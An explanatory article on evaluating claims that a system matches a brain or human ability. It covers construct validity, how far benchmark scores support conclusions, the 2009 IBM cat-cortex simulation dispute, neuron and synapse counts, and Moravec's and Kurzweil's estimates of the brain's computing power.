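# How to judge claims that an AI system matches a brain or a human level of ability

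## What it means to say a machine matches a brain or a person

An equivalence claim is a statement that a system matches a named animal, person or group of people in some respect. Researchers, companies and journalists make such claims about computer models of nervous systems, which they compare with the brain of a fly, a mouse or a cat, and about artificial intelligence (AI) programs, which they compare with students, professionals or humans in general. People infer the equivalence from something they count, record or score, rather than observing it directly.

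In 2009 news outlets reported that IBM researchers had simulated a cat's brain, but other scientists soon disputed that description. The researchers had run a network with roughly as many model nerve cells and connections as a cat's cortex, the outer layer of its brain. In March 2023 Forbes reported that GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, beats 90% of lawyers trying to pass the bar. OpenAI had given the model a simulated bar exam, the American licensing exam for lawyers, and compared its score with those of human candidates. Branford and Kraft (2026) cite the Forbes story in *The Benchmark Trap* as a case of journalists relying on test scores to report on AI. They argue that such scores turn a limited technical performance into public evidence of qualities such as "reasoning".

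The story about the cell count and the one about the exam mark have the same form. In each, the system is about equal to an animal or a group of people on something measurable, and the reporter concludes that they are equal in something else. Stated in full, such a claim has six parts.

| Part of the claim | Simulated cat brain | Bar exam |
|---|---|---|
| System | A network of model neurons on a supercomputer | GPT-4 in early 2023 |
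| Reference: the animal, person or group on the other side | A cat (strictly, a cat's cortex) | People sitting the exam |
| Respect in which they match | Being a working model of the brain | Legal ability |
| Proxy: the observable quantity | Number of neurons and connections | Exam score |
| Test conditions | Simplified cells and wiring | A simulated exam |
| Inference from proxy to respect | A network of that size works as the brain does | A system with that score can do what able lawyers do |

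Psychologists call the unobserved quality in the third row a construct. Many of the problems with headline claims come from small shifts from one row to another. Most people who sit a bar exam are not yet lawyers, so saying that a system "beats 90% of lawyers" because of its exam score changes the reference from test-takers to lawyers. Saying "cat's brain" instead of "cat's cortex" also changes the reference, from one part of the brain to the whole.

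### Outputs and what produces them

A neuron is a nerve cell. Signals from other cells raise or lower the voltage across its membrane. When the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second and travels along the cell's output fibre. The spike affects other neurons at synapses, the junctions between cells, mostly by releasing a chemical. Synapses differ in strength, and many change with use, which is a large part of how animals learn. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. It doesn't show how each neuron responds to the signals it receives.

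Large brain models often use point neurons, which have no shape or branches and consist of one or a few equations. A common textbook version follows a single voltage V:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + R·I

Here V₀ is the resting voltage, I is the incoming current, R is the membrane's resistance, and τ sets how fast the voltage returns to rest. When V reaches the threshold, the program records a spike and resets V. A computer can run a billion copies of this equation, and the modeller can truthfully report a billion neurons, but that count doesn't measure how much of a real neuron's work each copy does.

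A simulation reproduces a system's outputs, whether or not the internal causes are the same. An emulation also reproduces the internal causal dynamics that produce those outputs, at a stated level of detail. Suppose an animated fly walks across a screen. If a programmer copied its leg movements from film, it is at best a simulation. If model neurons wired like a real fly's drive its model muscles, it is a candidate for an emulation at the level of cells and connections, but not of the molecules inside them. The two may look the same to a viewer until somebody removes a few of the model neurons and checks whether the gait changes as it would in a real fly.

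Tests of ability measure performance, which is what a system does under given conditions. Performance may reveal, understate or overstate competence, the underlying ability. For example, a student's score on an algebra test can understate her ability if the test is in a language she reads badly, or overstate it if she has a stolen answer key.

### Construct validity

Psychologists worked on this problem first, because anxiety and intelligence, like legal ability, can't be observed directly. They call such a quality a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which evidence and argument support treating a measurement as a measurement of that construct. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the classic account, written by two members of an American Psychological Association committee that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what testers should investigate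 before publishing a test. It begins with easier cases. An employer who wants to predict job performance can wait and compare it with the test scores. A school that wants to replace dictation with a multiple-choice spelling test can give pupils both and compare the results. Construct validity becomes the issue when no outcome or set of tasks fully defines the quality being tested, so the tester has to argue from indirect evidence. "Human-level intelligence" and "being a working model of a cat's brain" are both qualities of this kind.

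Their example is an imaginary test X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 a perfect one.) The figure needs no interpretation if X is used only to predict sweating. A claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because X might just as well measure academic ambition. X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. These results make anxiety a fairly good explanation of the scores and ambition an unlikely one.

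A theory of what anxiety does, however sketchy, connects these results. Cronbach and Meehl call such a theory a nomological network, a set of lawlike statements that connect constructs with one another and with observations. Without the network, a claim about a construct yields no predictions, so no result could count against it. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) extends this requirement to language models, arguing that researchers who credit models with reasoning based on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) should first say how reasoning relates to other abilities and to observable results. The network psychologists have built for people may not apply to models. A law graduate with a high exam score has usually studied for years and has a good deal of common sense, but a model can get the same score without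 either.

It is sometimes possible to put a rough number on construct validity. Suppose a test of creativity correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, and creativity by definition has nothing to do with knowledge. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common, so at least 16% of the creativity test's reliable variation concerns something other than creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with success at a laboratory problem that calls for creativity, then 36% is a tentative lower bound for the share that creativity explains. The true share would lie between 36% and 84%. Cronbach and Meehl hoped for bounds like these at most, and doubted that a single coefficient could generally express construct validity.

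Proxies can still be useful. People first judged temperature by touch, and a column of mercury is not an obvious measure of heat. But its readings agreed with touch, different observers got the same readings, and melting points measured with it were far more consistent. By the time a physical theory explained why, people trusted the thermometer more than touch. A neuron count or an exam score could become as trusted if it were validated as thoroughly.

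In 1955 the types of validity were still separate, and a tester could choose among them. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, objected to that choice. He argued that validity is a property of what a score means and of the actions people base on it, not of the test itself. Validity is then a single judgement that draws on evidence about the tasks, the thought processes behind the answers, the scoring rule, other groups and settings, other measures, and the social consequences of using the test.

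Messick also identified two ways a score can go wrong. A test may be too narrow and leave out part of the construct, as an exam without clients leaves out part of a lawyer's job. Scores may also depend on something outside the construct. If a test of subject knowledge requires a lot of reading, people who know the subject but read poorly will score lower, and pupils who already know one of the passages will score higher. Similarly, a language model's score may be too high because the exam questions were in its training text, or too low because the scoring program rejects the format of a correct answer.

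Disputes over equivalence claims often involve content validity, the extent to which the tasks cover the whole construct and not just the parts that are easy to test. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) reports an analysis that sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the model capabilities listed under the European Union's AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6% went to hallucination, the tendency to make things up, and none went to self-replication or evading human oversight.

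Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same construct. Discriminant validity, which is easy to forget, is difference from measures of other constructs. For the cat simulation, a discriminant check might mean shuffling the connections and running the network again. If the shuffled network does just as well on the chosen measure, the measure tracks the network's size and little that is specific to a cat's brain. Predictive validity is how well a score predicts results outside the test, such as whether systems with higher exam scores do better legal work. Developers often supply no such evidence. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which slightly under half came with no validation of the construct.

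### From a score to a decision

Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing, turned these ideas into a procedure in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (1990). He complained that testers had plenty of advice on how to collect evidence but very little on which evidence to collect. He proposed writing out the reasoning that leads from the score to the conclusion, then looking for evidence where that reasoning is most doubtful.

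Kane's example is a college algebra test. Students who score at or above the cutoff go straight into calculus, and the others take a remedial algebra course. Suppose John passes with a 60.

The first step is scoring, in which somebody turns what John wrote into the number 60. The score can be wrong because the answer key is wrong or because the scoring rule rewards the wrong thing. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give an example from ImageNet, a contest in which programs label photographs. A program got full credit if the official label was among its five guesses. For a photograph of a miniature schnauzer, a program that guessed the right breed along with "tiger" and "shovel" would get full credit, while one that guessed two other kinds of schnauzer and an Irish terrier would fail. Caban cites a worse case, in which a software agent that did nothing passed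 38% of the airline-booking tasks in a test.

Next is generalization. The college does not care how John did on 6 May in auditorium B with Professor Jones marking. It takes 60 as roughly what he would get on any similar paper, on another day, from another marker. For AI benchmarks Freiesleben and Zezulka state this step exactly. A model f has an average error on n test cases,

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

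where ℓ measures how far the model's answer f(xᵢ) is from the correct answer yᵢ. From this average the evaluator infers the error to expect on new cases. The inference is sound if the test cases are independent of the model, come independently from one and the same source, and are numerous enough.

When researchers rebuilt ImageNet's test set using the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, but their order stayed the same. The researchers attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the images were collected. Such a drop could still undermine a claim that a model has reached human level, because that claim depends on how the model's score compares with a human score, and human scores might not fall by the same amount on the new photographs.

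Extrapolation is a further inference, from test results to behaviour unlike the test. John answered separate multiple-choice questions, but in the calculus course he will have to use algebra within longer problems for months. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes sellers of legal-research software who advertised it as free of hallucinations because they had built it to ground its answers in retrieved documents. A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

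Another inference goes from the score to the construct, such as that John is competent in algebra or that GPT-4 can reason about law. This inference requires a theory of why the score came out as it did, and several theories usually fit. Reynolds illustrates this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. All the emeralds that anyone has examined so far are green. They are also "grue", a made-up word for things that are green if somebody examines them before a certain future date and blue if not. The evidence fits both descriptions equally well, but they imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date. Likewise, good marks on a legal benchmark fit both "general legal reasoning" and "recognizing patterns in questions from familiar sources". These two explanations imply different results when a client wants a memo on current law with citations, but testing the model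 on a thousand more questions of the old type may not show which one is right.

Finally, the college puts John in calculus. Kane lists assumptions behind this decision that people seldom state. The remedial course must teach what the weaker students lack, and students who pass the test must have little to gain from that course. The decision also depends on values, such as how much the college should spend to keep students from failing calculus.

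Kane later quoted the rule that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link. Caban uses a harsher rule, multiplying the shares of valid signal that remain after each step. If an evaluation loses 30% of its valid signal in the choice of tasks, 20% in the use of simulated customers and 25% in the marking, it keeps at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42%. Caban is right that several modest doubts can add up to a serious one, but the calculation should remain a heuristic, as Caban presents it, because it needs a validity figure for every stage, and Cronbach and Meehl gave good reasons to doubt that such figures exist.

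Reynolds first asks whether the steps form a chain at all. One study may show that a language model answers exam questions well, and another that lawyers catch most of the errors in a finished product built on that model. Both concern "legal work" and both may be sound, but the second doesn't start from the first's result, because the two studies differ in system, tasks and outcome. Reynolds therefore wants evaluators to write down exactly what each study started from and what it reached, and to check that each step starts where the previous one ended. The bar exam story would fail that check because its reference changes from exam candidates to lawyers.

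### What forecasters and policymakers have at stake

A loose inference in a newspaper does readers little harm, but it does more when a consequence depends on the milestone. For example, whoever writes a forecasting question about human-level AI must say what will count as reaching it, so that the question can be resolved. Passing an exam is an easy criterion to check, but people will still read the forecast as a date for machines that can do what humans do. The forecast can then be correct by its own criterion and still mislead people who plan around it.

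Rules that rely on benchmarks have the same weakness. Caban points out that companies and officials base deployment decisions, safety certifications and claims of legal compliance on benchmark scores. Branford and Kraft note that the EU's AI Act calls for benchmarking the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems, and they expect the results to affect which systems may enter the market. If a benchmark is a poor proxy, a rule that sets a threshold on it can block a harmless system or allow a dangerous one.

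People also disagree about how to define human-level ability. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares rival definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI). One family requires a system to match or exceed human performance on most cognitive tasks. Another, which includes the definition in OpenAI's charter, requires it to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A system might meet the cognitive definition but fall well short of the economic one because it is unreliable or employers are slow to change. Two forecasters using different definitions could then agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether AGI had arrived.

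Cronbach and Meehl foresaw this kind of deadlock. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the first that a test works will convince the second that it doesn't. They asked anyone who proposes a test to state the theory behind it clearly enough for others to reject it. They added that, for people who have to act on the scores, the burden of proof is on the test.

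## Counts of neurons and synapses

Size is the easiest feature of a brain to compare with a computer model. Modellers know exactly how many neurons and synapses their programs contain, and biologists have published estimates for many animals. When the two numbers are close, modellers may be tempted to name the model after the animal.

### The IBM cat-cortex dispute

On 18 November 2009 Dharmendra Modha of IBM's Almaden Research Center and his team announced that their program C2 had simulated a network larger than a cat's cortex. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the work as part of a project to build brain-like chips. IBM gave the network's size in round numbers, as 1 billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses. The largest model in the team's paper, *The Cat is Out of the Bag*, had 1.62 billion neurons and 8.87 trillion synapses, or about 5,485 synapses per neuron. The margin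 over the cat widened in 2017, when Jardim-Messeder and colleagues found about 250 million neurons in a cat's cortex, less than a sixth of the number in C2's model.

Modha (2009) described the model in a post on his website the same day. The neurons were point neurons that also adapted, so they fired less readily after a run of spikes. (A modeller can add adaptation to the voltage equation with one more variable that rises with each spike, holds the voltage down and then decays.) The synapses imitated four common types of channel and changed strength with use. Much of the wiring followed a statistical map from a study of cat cortex. Such a map gives the typical number of connections between types of cell, and the program draws individual connections at random to fit, so the result is not a connectome of any cat. The model also included the thalamus, which relays signals to and from the cortex,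 but its cortex did not yet have separate areas for vision or movement, or the long fibres that join them.

Modha said the simulation ran 100 to 1,000 times slower than real time. In one example from *IBM Unveils a New Brain Simulator* (Adee, 2009), the computer took 500 seconds to simulate 5 seconds of activity, while drawing 1.4 megawatts.

Modha was fairly careful in describing his work in his post. He called the simulation "cat-scale" and joked that it did not chase the rat-scale one from 2007. He included a picture of activity spreading through the network in the shape of IBM's logo, but warned that the network was not learning the logo. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009), he corrected every journalist who called the simulation a cat brain.

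In a less precise press release, IBM (2009) announced the first "near real-time" simulation beyond the scale of a cat cortex, although by Modha's own figures the program ran at least 100 times slower than real time. IBM also presented the work as progress toward a computer that "simulates and emulates" the brain's abilities for sensation, perception, action and cognition.

Reporters went further. TechRadar's *IBM's latest supercomputer is cleverer than a cat* (2009) treated a count of parts as a ranking of intelligence. Two years later, the headline of Scientific American's *IBM Simulates 4.5 percent of the Human Brain* also credited the company with "All of the Cat Brain". Both claims are based on size. The same network can have more parts than a cat's brain and about a twentieth as many as a human's, so the result depends on which brain the writer chooses for comparison.

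On 23 November Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne in Switzerland, sent an angry letter to IBM's chief technology officer, with copies to reporters. He called the announcement a scam, a hoax and a PR stunt, as Burt (2009), in *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam*, reported the next day. Apart from the insults, the letter contained some specific objections:

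- The neurons were mere points. They had no branches and no detailed ion channels (the molecular pores that produce a neuron's electrical signals), so nearly everything in a real neuron was missing. He thought the synapses trivial as well, and the learning rule a poor use of one he had discovered himself.
- The technique was old. His own group had run tens of millions of such points years earlier as a benchmark test, and he thought any of several existing programs could run a billion on a big enough computer.
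- The result was nowhere near a cat. He placed it below an ant's brain in complexity and, as quoted in Popular Science's *Rat Brain Modelers Denounce IBM's Cat Brain Simulation*, wrote that no qualified neuroscientist would think it close to a cat's.
- Calling it a cat simulation deceived the public, and he considered that unethical.

Markram was also Modha's competitor, as the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung explains in Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*. In 2005 IBM and Markram's institution had agreed to simulate a brain on IBM's Blue Gene supercomputer, a project Markram named Blue Brain. Relations soured when Modha started a rival project inside IBM. Earlier in 2009 Markram had promised in a lecture to simulate a human brain within ten years, and he told IEEE Spectrum that he wanted a machine that would be conscious and talk back to him. Modha also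 expected that a near real-time simulation at human scale might be possible in 2019. Neither had produced a working simulation of a human brain by the end of that year.

Although Markram was a rival, he was right about the neurons, since Modha had published much the same description of them. He was less accurate about his colleagues. Jim Olds, a neuroscientist who directed an institute at George Mason University, had told Adee that each neuron in C2 was a faithful reproduction of what was then known, which is hard to reconcile with a cell that has no branches. A few days later Olds was more cautious, telling IEEE Spectrum that neuroscience had no theory of which parts of a brain a model must include.

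Without such a theory, it is hard to say how much Markram's extra detail was worth. Terrence Sejnowski, a computational neuroscientist, compared the two projects in Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* and put them at opposite extremes, one simple and the other realistic. Markram's was the realistic one, with neurons that had branches and a full range of ion channels. But the large simulations from both groups looked more like sleep or epilepsy than cat behavior. Neither had senses or muscles, and both lacked the cerebellum, which organizes movement, and the amygdala, which is involved in emotion. Seung asked, "How do we know that Markram isn't a scammer too?" He thought that Blue Brain had no clear criterion of success, and he pointed out that Markram also had to connect his neurons at random, because nobody had a connectome of the cortex.

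The charge that the technique was old is only partly fair. Ben Chandler, a doctoral student at Boston University who worked for IBM's competitors on the same DARPA project, doubted that other simulators could handle 147,000 processors. He was impressed that IBM's team had spread the work across them with a deviation of only 0.3%. NEST, one of the programs on Markram's list, did run networks of a billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025, *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*), but only after 2009.

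Modha's team also won a Gordon Bell Prize the day after the announcement. Defenders cited the prize and Markram was appalled by it, but it is a supercomputing prize, and the judges were not assessing whether the simulation matched a cat's brain. Vu (2009) writes in *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner* that they gave it for techniques that reached new levels of performance on a real application.

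Modha did offer some biological evidence, which is a better kind of evidence than a count. When the team stimulated the model, activity spread in a pattern that he found remarkably similar to recordings from real brains. In some runs, the network alternated between active and quiet periods, as brains do in sleep. But he described no control with scrambled wiring, so it isn't clear whether these patterns depended on the statistics of cat cortex or would appear in many large networks of this type.

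The number of synapses simulated rose with the computer's memory. Modha listed four simulations, each on a larger machine than the last, and the amount of memory per synapse was nearly the same in all four.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Memory (terabytes) | Bytes per synapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of a mouse, December 2006 | 8 million | 52 billion | 1 | 19 |
| Rat, April 2007 | 58 million | 461 billion | 8 | 17 |
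| 1% of a human, March 2009 | 200 million | 1.97 trillion | 32 | 16 |
| Cat, November 2009 | 1.62 billion | 8.87 trillion | 144 | 16 |

The program has to store a few numbers for each synapse, such as its strength and the cell it leads to. These take 16 to 19 bytes per synapse, so the maximum number of synapses is roughly the available memory divided by that figure. IBM went from a simulation on the scale of part of a mouse brain to one on the scale of a cat brain in three years, mainly because it gained access to bigger computers. It did not have to learn how a cat's brain differs from a mouse's. The synapse count therefore has poor discriminant validity as a measure of how cat-like a simulation is, because it closely tracks computer memory.

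### Larger counts since 2009

In *10¹⁴*, Wong, Preissl and colleagues (2012) describe an IBM simulation with 530 billion neurons, about six times as many as the human brain has, and 137 trillion synapses, a number comparable to the human brain's. The connections were based on a database of macaque anatomy rather than human anatomy. Each run simulated half a second of activity and took about 13 minutes, which is 1,542 times slower than real time.

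Wong and colleagues were testing the design of a computer chip, and their "neurons" were simplified parts of it. They wrote plainly that they had not built a biologically realistic simulation of the human brain. They aimed for 100 trillion synapses because that was DARPA's target, which was inspired by the human brain. They cite two estimates of the human number, 60 trillion and 240 trillion, so a machine could match the lower estimate with only a quarter of the synapses it would need to match the higher one.

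More recent claims often concern neuromorphic computers, which use chips designed to run model neurons. Intel announced Hala Point in April 2024, with 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. It compared the neuron count to that of an owl's brain or a capuchin monkey's cortex, but added that the machine was not meant to model brains. In August 2025 Zhejiang University in China presented Darwin Monkey, which has over 2 billion neurons and over 100 billion synapses, and described its neuron count as approaching that of a macaque.

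These figures give the size of the largest network the chips can hold, which is the same whether the machine is running a model of a monkey's visual system, running a program that sorts photographs, or sitting idle. In 2009, IBM had at least run a network based on cortical data.

The macaque comparison also depends on which part of the brain one counts. In 2007 the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues reported about 6.4 billion neurons in the brain of a rhesus macaque. Darwin Monkey has a little under a third of that. About 1.7 billion of the macaque's neurons are in its cortex, so the machine does match a macaque if one counts only the cortex. The 2009 headlines about a cat brain were also based on the cortex alone.

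The match is much worse for synapses. Darwin Monkey has about 50 per neuron. Golosio and colleagues used a model of 32 visual areas of the macaque cortex, built at natural density. It has 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses, or about 5,860 synapses per neuron. At that ratio, 2 billion neurons would need almost 12 trillion synapses, and Darwin Monkey has room for less than 1% of that number.

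Some reports have credited researchers with simulating a human cortex on JUPITER, a supercomputer in Jülich, Germany. Golosio and colleagues developed software for simulations of that size, but the runs in their paper used smaller machines. The largest run simulated 230.4 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses on 1,024 graphics processors (GPUs) of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. They project that JUPITER could hold a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, with 87 times as many neurons as their largest run.

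To find out whether larger networks would fit in memory, the team had four processors each build their share of a much larger network, as if thousands of others were building the rest, and recorded how much memory this took. No spikes travelled through the network, because most of it did not exist. This is a good way to plan a simulation, but it can't show how the full network would behave.

Even at full size, that test network would bear little resemblance to a human brain. It has two populations of neurons, one that excites other cells and one that inhibits them. Each neuron receives 11,250 connections from neurons that the program picks at random, sometimes including the receiving neuron itself. The network has no cortical layers or areas, and a neuron is as likely to connect to a distant cell as to a close one. Golosio and colleagues point out that in a real cortex, many connections reach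 only a few hundred micrometres sideways, and a limited fraction of neurons send fibres to remote areas.

Shuffling the connections, the control suggested earlier for the cat simulation, would not help here because it would produce another random network of the same kind. Nothing the network did could therefore be evidence that it works like a human cortex in particular. The macaque model in the same paper is much easier to justify as a model of an animal, even though it has only one fifty-sixth as many neurons as the largest random network. Its areas correspond to real ones, and the researchers run it in a state meant to reflect the resting brain activity of lightly anaesthetized monkeys.

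| Network or machine | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's C2, 2009 | 1.62 billion | 8.87 trillion | 5,485 |
| IBM's chip simulation, 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | 258 |
| Hala Point, 2024 (capacity) | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | 111 |
| Darwin Monkey, 2025 (capacity) | 2 billion | 100 billion | 50 |
| Random network on Leonardo, 2025 | 230 million | 2.59 trillion | 11,250 |
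| Random network on JUPITER (projection) | 20 billion | 100 trillion | 5,000 |
| Model of macaque visual cortex | 4.13 million | 24.2 billion | 5,860 |
| Human cortex, by the estimate in Adee's report | 20 billion | 200 trillion | 10,000 |

The systems rank differently depending on the column. IBM's 2012 simulation has by far the most neurons, but each neuron has about a fortieth as many synapses as a human neuron. C2, which Markram called a hoax, is much closer to the biological ratio of synapses to neurons than either of the newer neuromorphic machines. But a realistic ratio isn't enough either to show that a system matches a brain, since the random networks also have one.

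### Elephants, people and bees

The number of neurons in a brain seems to be a poor measure of ability, since it would rank elephants above humans. In 2014, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted about 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. Elephants are clever, but few people would say that they are as capable as humans at most of the tasks that AI companies want to automate.

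One reasonable reply is to count only the neurons in the cortex. Nearly 98% of the elephant's neurons are in its cerebellum, and its cortex has about 5.6 billion, compared with about 16 billion in a human cortex. If the cortex is what matters for reasoning, humans again rank above elephants. But choosing the cortex requires a theory about which neurons support which abilities, and the raw count had seemed attractive because it needed no theory. Humans may not have the highest cortical count either. Mortensen and colleagues, who used a different counting method, estimated in 2014 that a long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its cortex, more than twice the human number.

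Even a small number of neurons can support complex behaviour. A honeybee has about a million, one for every 86,000 in a human brain. It can find its way home from flowers several kilometres away and tell other bees the direction and distance of food by dancing. In experiments, bees have also learned to choose whichever of two patterns matches one they have just seen, and then applied the rule to colours they had not trained on. Hala Point has room for over a thousand times as many neurons as a bee has, but filling a thousandth of it with a random network would not reproduce a bee's abilities.

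The same point applies to the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has even fewer neurons, about 300. Any home computer in 2009 could have matched that count, but Chandler told IEEE Spectrum that year that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet made a synthetic worm. Seung explained that biologists had the worm's connectome, but it did not show which synapses excite the next cell and which inhibit it, and biologists also lacked good models of the individual neurons.

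Seung also gave a reason why the missing information differs between species. The worm's 300 neurons belong to about 100 types, so almost every pair needs its own model. A human brain has far fewer types than neurons, so he expected most of its information to lie in the wiring. If he is right, a count leaves out the most important part of both brains, which is mainly what each cell does in the worm and how the cells connect in the human.

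### Where size matters

Size still matters. Richard Granger, a brain researcher at Dartmouth College, told IEEE Spectrum that big-brained mammals can do far more than small-brained ones, apparently without severely diminishing returns. A model that reproduces every neuron of a macaque's brain must also have as many neurons as the macaque. Darwin Monkey's capacity of about 2 billion is too small, which rules out a cell-by-cell emulation of the whole brain on that machine. A neuron count can therefore refute a claim of emulation but can't establish one. It is weaker evidence against a claim about behaviour alone, because a program can imitate what an animal does without having a model neuron for each real one.

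Large networks can also behave differently from small ones. In *A case study in the functional consequences of scaling the sizes*, Joglekar, Chariker and colleagues (2019) gradually removed neurons from a realistic, full-size model of part of a monkey's visual cortex. When they changed nothing else, the model stopped working properly. After they adjusted the strengths of the synapses, models 10 to 20 times smaller recovered normal firing rates and could still distinguish the angles of lines. But the voltages inside the cells no longer fluctuated as in real neurons, and the models did worse at functions that depend on interactions between cortical neurons.

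Some simple arithmetic shows why such adjustments are imperfect. Suppose a neuron receives K excitatory inputs. Each fires independently at random, ν times a second on average, and each spike raises the neuron's voltage by J. Over one second, if we ignore leakage,

mean input = K·J·ν, and variance = K·J²·ν.

If a modeller cuts the number of inputs by a factor c, each synapse has to be c times stronger to keep the mean the same. The variance is then (K/c)·(cJ)²·ν, which is c times what it was. Going from 5,000 synapses per neuron to 50 means c = 100, so the random fluctuations, which grow with the square root of the variance, become ten times as large. The modeller can instead strengthen the synapses by only √c, which preserves the variance but reduces the mean to a tenth. A constant current can make up the difference, but then nine tenths of the neuron's average input no longer comes from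 other neurons. Inhibition in real networks can cancel much of the mean, but the trade-off between preserving the mean and preserving the variance remains.

The number of neurons matters as well as the number of synapses. In a random network of N neurons that each receive K inputs, any two neurons share about K/N of their inputs. With K = 5,000 and N = 10,000, they share half, and this alone tends to make them fire together. With the same K and 20 billion neurons, they share almost none. To find out whether synchronized firing in a model comes from its wiring or only from its small size, a researcher may have to run a larger model.

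The engineering behind these simulations has scientific value. Golosio and colleagues reduced the time needed to build the macaque model from 686 seconds to 55.5, and their random network fairly tested the hardest part of such simulations, moving spikes between thousands of processors. Modha compared C2 to an electron microscope, a tool that other scientists could use to study the brain. Modellers can also use the same computing capacity for more realistic cells instead of more cells. In 2025, for example, a team simulated a mouse cortex of about nine million detailed neurons on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku.

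## Estimates of computing power

An estimate of computing power is the number of operations per second that a computer would need to do what the brain does. Unlike a count of neurons, it accounts for how much work each neuron does. Older estimates are in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. Newer ones are mostly in FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, which are additions, multiplications and similar steps on numbers stored in a kind of scientific notation. Neurons don't carry out instructions, so researchers can't measure a brain's figure directly. They infer it from a task that a brain and a program can both do, or from the computation needed to model the brain's parts.

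### Moravec's retina and Kurzweil's charts

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, derived the best-known estimate from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina sends its output through about a million fibres. Moravec took each fibre's signal to be one detection of an edge or a movement, repeated ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for one such detection. Therefore:

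retina = 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second = 1,000 MIPS

brain = 1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS

The 100,000 is the ratio of the brain's volume to the retina's.

The first line assumes that the retina only detects edges and motion. The second assumes that a cubic centimetre of brain does as much computing as a cubic centimetre of retina. Scaling by neurons instead would have given an estimate of 1 million MIPS for the brain, because Moravec put the retina at 100 million neurons and the brain at 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that he did scale by neuron count in the 1980s and got a tenth of his later figure. He switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The volume ratio is also doubtful, because he described the retina as less than a centimetre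 square, but anatomists usually put its area at about 11 square centimetres. With that area and his thickness of half a millimetre, the brain would be less than 3,000 times as large as the retina.

Moravec estimated the computing power needed to simulate a brain rather than emulate one. His figure allows each neuron 1,000 instructions per second, which he thought was probably too few to model a real neuron. He had in mind very efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, so he also assumed that somebody could write such programs for the whole brain.

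Moravec then placed animals and machines on a single chart of speed and memory. An animal's position is that of the smallest general-purpose computer needed to mimic its behaviour (Moravec, 1998, *Power and Presence*). He put a housefly, with 100,000 neurons, at 100 MIPS, the same as the computer in Navlab, a self-driving vehicle. Navlab could follow a road but couldn't find food or a mate, so the two match only in estimated computing resources. Moravec also used labels loosely, calling 1 MIPS "insect brainpower" although his figure for the fly was 100 times higher.

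Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its chess chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about 1/30 of his figure for a person. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply 1/30 of his brainpower to chess, and took the near-equal match as support for his estimate. But nobody had measured that fraction. If the brain had 100 times more computing power, Moravec could have said that Kasparov used 1/3,000 of it, and the chess result would have fitted just as well.

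The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized such comparisons. His charts in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) show how many calculations per second $1,000 buys in each year, with horizontal lines for one insect brain, one mouse brain, one human brain and all human brains. According to Dettmers (2015), Kurzweil forecast that the hardware for a human brain would arrive in 2020 and AI with human intelligence or better in 2030, because programmers can only develop the software once fast machines exist. On this view, a computer that reaches the mouse line is not yet as clever as a mouse. Dettmers sees the same pattern in deep learning, where sound ideas from the 1990s became practical only when researchers could run them on graphics processors.

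The year when computers match the brain's computing power also depends on the budget and on which estimate of the brain's computing power is used. Grace (2015) calculated what several of these estimates would cost in hardware at 2015 rates, including three from a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of emulating a brain at different levels of detail.

| Estimate for a human brain | Operations per second | Cost per hour in 2015 |
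|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ instructions (about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s) | $3 |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom: spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | $100,000 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom: electrical activity within cells | 10²² | $1 billion |
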